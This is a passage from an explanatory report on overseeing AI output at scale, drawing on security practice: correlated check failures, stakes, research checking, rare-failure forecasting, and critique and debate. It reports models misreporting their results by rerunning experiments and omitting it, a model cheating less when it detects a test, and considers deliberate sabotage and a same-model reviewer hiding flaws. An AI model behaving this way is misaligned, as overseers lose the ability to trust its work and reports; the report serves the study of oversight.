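If the layers are independent, the share of defects each one catches does not depend on what the earlier layers caught. After the parser, 450 defects remain, then 180 after the tests, 54 after the AI reviewer and 38 after the experts.

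Now suppose 100 of the 500 defects come from blind spots the model shares with its checkers. Each layer would still catch the same share of the 500, so the team's measurements of each layer would not change. But the layers would catch a larger share of the 400 ordinary defects and few of the shared ones. The risk ranking would also be no better than chance at finding shared defects, so the 1,000 artifacts the experts read would contain only a tenth of them.

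| Layer | Defects left if independent | Ordinary defects caught | Shared defects caught | Defects left if correlated (ordinary + shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | | | 400 + 100 = 500 |
| Parser | 450 | 12.5% | 0% | 350 + 100 = 450 |
| Tests and simulated attacks | 180 | 72.5% | 10% | 96 + 90 = 186 |
| AI reviewer | 54 | 85% | 10% | 14 + 81 = 95 |
| Expert reading | 38 | 36% | 6% | 9 + 76 = 85 |
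| Staged release | 24 | 36% | 36% | 6 + 49 = 55 |

If the layers are independent, 24 defective artifacts escape, compared with 55 if they are correlated. Staged release works equally well on both kinds of defect, because a crash is visible whatever the model misunderstood. In both cases, more than 90% of the escaped defects are silent.

The gap widens after release. Suppose weekly simulated attacks and incident reviews run for three months. If they are independent of the earlier checks and find 30% of the silent defects, 17 defects remain in use. If they instead find 36% of the ordinary silent defects and 6% of the shared ones, about 50 remain.

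The team would have trouble telling which case it was in, because a random sample of 400 released artifacts would contain about one defect in the independent case and about two in the correlated case. The experts might also fail to recognise a shared defect when they read it.

Having the experts do more of the same reading would not help much either. If they read 2,000 artifacts instead of 1,000, they would catch about five more of the 81 shared defects that reach them. A new check that caught half of the 76 they leave behind would stop 38 before staged release. The check would need information that the model lacks, such as attack variants collected from real intrusions.

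## What security work shows about overseeing AI output in bulk

Teams outside security also have more AI output than they can read. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI work too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. For Trębacz and colleagues, the aim in coding is for people's ability to verify code to grow as quickly as AI's ability to produce it. If verification falls behind, people enter what the researchers call the "oh no zone", where they no longer have reliable control.

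Security teams have mostly developed ways to check more material than experts can read, which is a separate problem from checking material that is hard to judge. A thousand firewall rules are too many to read, though an expert could judge any one of them in minutes. A specialist may spend a week on a single paper about a new training method and still have doubts.

### Errors that people can afford

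Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, distinguishes low-stakes settings from high-stakes ones. A setting is low-stakes if a few decisions can't matter much, so people care only about average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. They can check a random sample of outputs, retrain the model when average performance drops, and accept the errors made in the meantime. In a high-stakes setting, even one error is unacceptable.

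Which setting applies depends on how much harm the worst single decision can do and how many decisions the model makes before a correction takes effect. In Christiano's formal version, the limit on the total shortfall compared with a well-behaved model grows in proportion to both, and to the square root of the total number of decisions. Making four times as many decisions therefore only doubles this limit, so the limit on the average shortfall per decision halves. If one decision can ruin the company, however, the limit is too high to be reassuring. The proof covers only learning systems simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks. It also assumes that people can tell how good each decision was.

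An ordinary alert rule is fairly low-stakes. If it raises too many alerts, analysts notice the same day. If it misses an attack, another rule may catch the attack, and the team can replace the faulty rule within hours of discovering the problem. Login code is much higher-stakes, because one flaw can let an attacker in and no later patch recovers stolen data. The stakes of AI-written research vary just as widely. A mistaken claim about a minor training trick wastes computing time until someone fails to reproduce the result. If the mistaken claim is that a model is safe to release, it can lead to harm before anyone repeats the experiment.

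Low-stakes decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates in thousands of small steps, none of which people understand. The exclusions in SigmaHQ's detection rules are a modest example. Each one suppressed a false alarm, but together they gave attackers a long list of filenames they could use to avoid detection. So a team that treats each decision as minor also has to measure the total effect.

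### Three premises from security

The case for applying security's methods to other AI output rests on three premises:

1. Checking a piece of work can cost less than producing it.
2. Running the work can settle some questions about it without relying on anyone's opinion.
3. People can repair errors that they find later.

If these conditions hold, people can run automatic checks on everything, read a random sample and correct any errors they missed. The conditions hold for many security artifacts. A solver finds a hole in a set of firewall rules in seconds, a simulated attack shows whether a detection rule fires, and a team can withdraw a bad rule. But a growing share of AI output consists of conclusions, assessments and data, which nobody can run the way they run code.

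AI research is the leading case of AI output that has to be overseen in bulk. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work and was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, so the estimate is also AI output that outsiders cannot easily check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data to monitor such figures.

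### Research conclusions

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested how much checking AI-written research needs. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. They compared the results with those of a published technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved none.

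Both models overstated their results. When their methods didn't work, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Their working notes show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, and chance moves each run by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of ten runs will average about 53, so a reader shown only that run will see a three-point improvement. A new run would probably reveal that the improvement was due to chance, because its expected score is still 50. Checking the claim therefore takes one run, while producing it took ten. The first premise still holds, though a training run takes far more compute than a syntax check.

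Repeating a run doesn't test every claim. Both models also overstated how new their methods were and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A reader has to know that work to notice. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of a model's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of having the model do it.

Running an experiment also does not settle what its result means. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which models did tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and people graded the results against the standards for its own staff. In one pilot experiment, the program ran as written, but GPT-6 Astra had set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs could not return an answer. Astra then wrongly presented these failures as a key finding about the abilities of the models it was testing.

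An automatic gate could catch that mistake by rejecting any experiment in which many answers hit the length limit. A program can check many other details of research, such as whether the code runs, the figures in the text match the data and the cited papers exist. Each gate removes one kind of error but does not show whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Hand grading also reveals differences that automated scores miss. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of automatically scored benchmarks. A team choosing between them on the index alone would not have seen this 17-point gap. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, so a team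 could not simply leave the grading to them.

Epoch AI tested a few tasks from one organisation, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. Because a grader has to find the faulty part, a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work needs no checking.

### Risk assessments and training data

A risk assessment is harder to check than an experiment because it often predicts that something rare will not happen. If a company judges the risk of a disaster to be low and no disaster follows, the judgement may have been right or the company may have been lucky. A detection rule that raises no alerts is ambiguous in the same way, but the team can test the rule with a simulated attack, while the company cannot rerun the year to test its judgement.

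The remaining option is to examine the reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the reasoning on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion on that subject. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. These objections are useful, and they came from specialists reading closely, but they leave the size of the risk unknown because a badly supported conclusion can still be true.

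Careful outside checking doesn't always settle the matter. Between August and October 2026, a METR team spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence the team saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other people cannot check METR's assessment against it.

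The premise about repair is weakest for training data. A team can delete a bad detection rule, but a model that has learned from bad data keeps what it learned until someone traces the behaviour back to the data and retrains it. By then the model may have written code, labels and training data for its successor. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems improve themselves with little human input, rare cases of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended) could become more frequent and less well understood.

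Suppose a fault affects one output in 10,000, and each generation of models passes it on at twice the rate. After seven generations, it affects 1.3% of outputs. A random sample of 300 outputs would miss the fault 97% of the time at the start but only about 2% of the time after seven generations, when the fault is also much harder to remove. Nobody has shown that faults double like this, but the example shows why a low error rate today doesn't guarantee that an error will be easy to repair later.

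Teams can keep faults repairable by recording which model produced each item, storing old versions and keeping some data that no model wrote. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare learned a similar lesson about updates. These measures help only after someone has noticed the fault.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

If each output has a chance p of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure in n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose p is one in a million:

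```
1,000 test outputs:        1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000     ≈ 0.1%
3,000,000 real outputs:    1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%
```

The test will almost certainly miss the failure, which will then almost certainly happen in use. AI companies already work at this scale. KSL reports that Anthropic's internal agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. At that rate, a failure with odds of one in a million would have occurred about 1,000 times. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. That figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the screen let through.

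*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to get more information from a test that found no failures. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a safe answer once may have a small chance of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They estimate it by asking many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful answer.

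Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will contain more dangerous ones. Jones and colleagues found that this growth follows a regular pattern. If the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the exponent shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

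| Most dangerous query in | Chance of a harmful answer | How known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 10^−6, or 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 queries | 10^−4, or 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 queries | 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 queries | 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries, each asked once, would probably contain no harmful answer. The developer could still tell from the pattern in the test's probabilities to expect a query that gets a harmful answer once in 60 attempts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test. To find the overall risk, they multiply the queries' chances of a safe answer and subtract the product from 1. This gives the same result as the formula above if every query is equally dangerous.

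The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader set of tests on the single most dangerous query, the average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical method. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one, which matters because underestimates give people false reassurance.

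A developer can use an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of ten to judge whether to expect no failures or hundreds, but it is much too rough to certify that a system is safe. The ten most dangerous queries in a small test also vary by chance. The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, which would not hold if people learned from their failed attempts.

A security team could apply the method by asking a model to write each detection rule 1,000 times and counting how many versions omit `-enc`. This would work because the team can detect the omission automatically by running a simulated attack. Research conclusions often have no such test, and an expert cannot grade 1,000 answers to every question. If nobody knows about a blind spot, nobody would count it, so its measured probability would be zero.

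### When the generator works against the check

The discussion so far assumes that the model's errors are unintentional. If a model instead produces bad work designed to pass the checks, some checks weaken more than others.

Random sampling works well against deliberate sabotage if the team chooses the sample after the model has submitted its work, because the model then cannot keep only the sampled items clean. If experts read 10% of a batch and the model has sabotaged 20 items, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. With only one sabotaged item, the chance is 10%. Sampling is therefore a strong deterrent to repeated sabotage in low-stakes work, but a weak defence when a single item can cause serious damage. Even when the sample contains a sabotaged item, the experts may miss it, because a deliberate flaw may look more innocent than an accidental one.

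Predictable gates are unreliable because a model that can predict the test, or merely detects that it is being tested, can pass and then misbehave elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

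This result comes from one task in a study that took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. Training may have taught the model to behave well on benchmarks, so the drop doesn't prove that it was trying to deceive anyone. Either way, a team that used only recognisable tests would have underestimated the problem almost fivefold. The obvious countermeasure is to draw test items from real work and grade them afterwards, so that the model has no cue that it is being tested.

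In the same study, peralice skimmed some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating and at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code. A reviewer should therefore compare the code with the requirement before reading the model's explanation.

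An AI reviewer built on the same model as the generator shares some of its unintentional errors. If the two also share an aim that conflicts with the team's, the reviewer may recognise a flaw and leave it out of its report. The review may then have no value, and adding more copies of the reviewer doesn't help.

Staged release is vulnerable too, because sabotaged code could behave well on the first machines and cause harm later. Mathematical proof requires the least trust in the generator. A proof checker rejects an invalid step whether it is a mistake or deliberate, but the proof protects against a harm only if someone other than the generator has written a specification that rules it out.

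### Critique and debate

Researchers have proposed two ways to use AI to help judge work that people find too difficult to judge alone. In critique-assisted review, a model lists possible faults and a person decides which are real. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner.

OpenAI uses critique-assisted review daily. Its code reviewer examines every change in the company's internal repositories, and about 80% of developers' reactions are positive, according to Trębacz and colleagues. These reactions are good evidence that developers find the comments useful, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewer misses, because developers can't react to a comment that was never made. Even the experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments found it hard to tell which were correct, because they hadn't written the code and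 didn't maintain it. Critique therefore shortens the search for faults, but a person must still judge whether each comment is correct, which can be just as difficult. Critique also draws attention to whatever the critic mentions, as the 2024 experiment with ChatGPT's reviews showed.

Debate is meant to ease that judgement by giving someone a reason to attack each claim. In the case of the useless training method whose best run scored 53, one model argues that the method works. Its opponent points out that there were ten runs and that the other nine averaged less than 50. The judge can then look in the log and count the runs without having to understand the method. Debate works best when the disagreement narrows like this to a point the judge can check.

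Some disagreements never narrow that far. A long argument can contain an error that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate, and then the more persuasive side may win. If both debaters miss the same kind of error, the opponent won't object to it. An AI judge that favours its own model's work would add another source of error.

Security's closest equivalent to debate is in the 2026 work on P2Patch, where an attacking agent competes with a patching agent. This contest produced stronger patches than a single pass did. A program settled each exchange by running the attack, so neither agent could win by sounding convincing. The results support using an opponent, but they don't show how well a person would judge a dispute that no program can settle.

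OpenAI's code reviewer likewise did better when it could search the project and run code. A team that adopts critique or debate should therefore require each side to produce something checkable where possible, such as a failing test, a log line or a passage in a cited paper.

### Whether evidence from security generalises

People who expect the evidence to apply in other fields can point out that security is a demanding place to test oversight, because its worst errors are silent, its experts are scarce, and attackers search for whatever the checks have missed. Methods that work there have a fair chance of working elsewhere. Random sampling, seeded defects and corrections for reviewers' mistakes also work the same way for medical summaries or research papers, provided experts can tell good items from bad ones. Trębacz and colleagues treat code review as one layer of oversight, alongside monitoring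 a model's reasoning, restricting its actions and checking the citations and proofs it supplies.

The opposing view is that oversight looks manageable in security because so much of the work has an oracle. Tests, solvers and simulated attacks produced the most convincing results, and all three need a precise question. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Evidence about AI's abilities has the same bias. Lorica notes that much of METR's evidence at Anthropic came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to more complex work. On this view, a team that sees checks catch 90% of defects in firewall rules has learned almost nothing about how many defects checks would catch in research.

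Both views can be right, because the procedures carry over even though the catch rates do not. A research group can adopt acceptance sampling now, but it has to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch, and it should expect a lower share than for code.

The main uncertainty is whether experts with ample time would recognise a bad item. An organisation can find out by having several experts judge the same items independently. If they mostly agree, and later evidence confirms their judgments, the remaining problem is the number of items, and security's methods apply, with trade-offs. If they disagree about half the items, a larger sample only measures their disagreement more precisely, and the organisation has to break the work into parts that people can judge.

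Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work. A person can see at a glance whether a chart is cluttered and can check its numbers against the data, but designing the experiment behind the chart still takes an expert.
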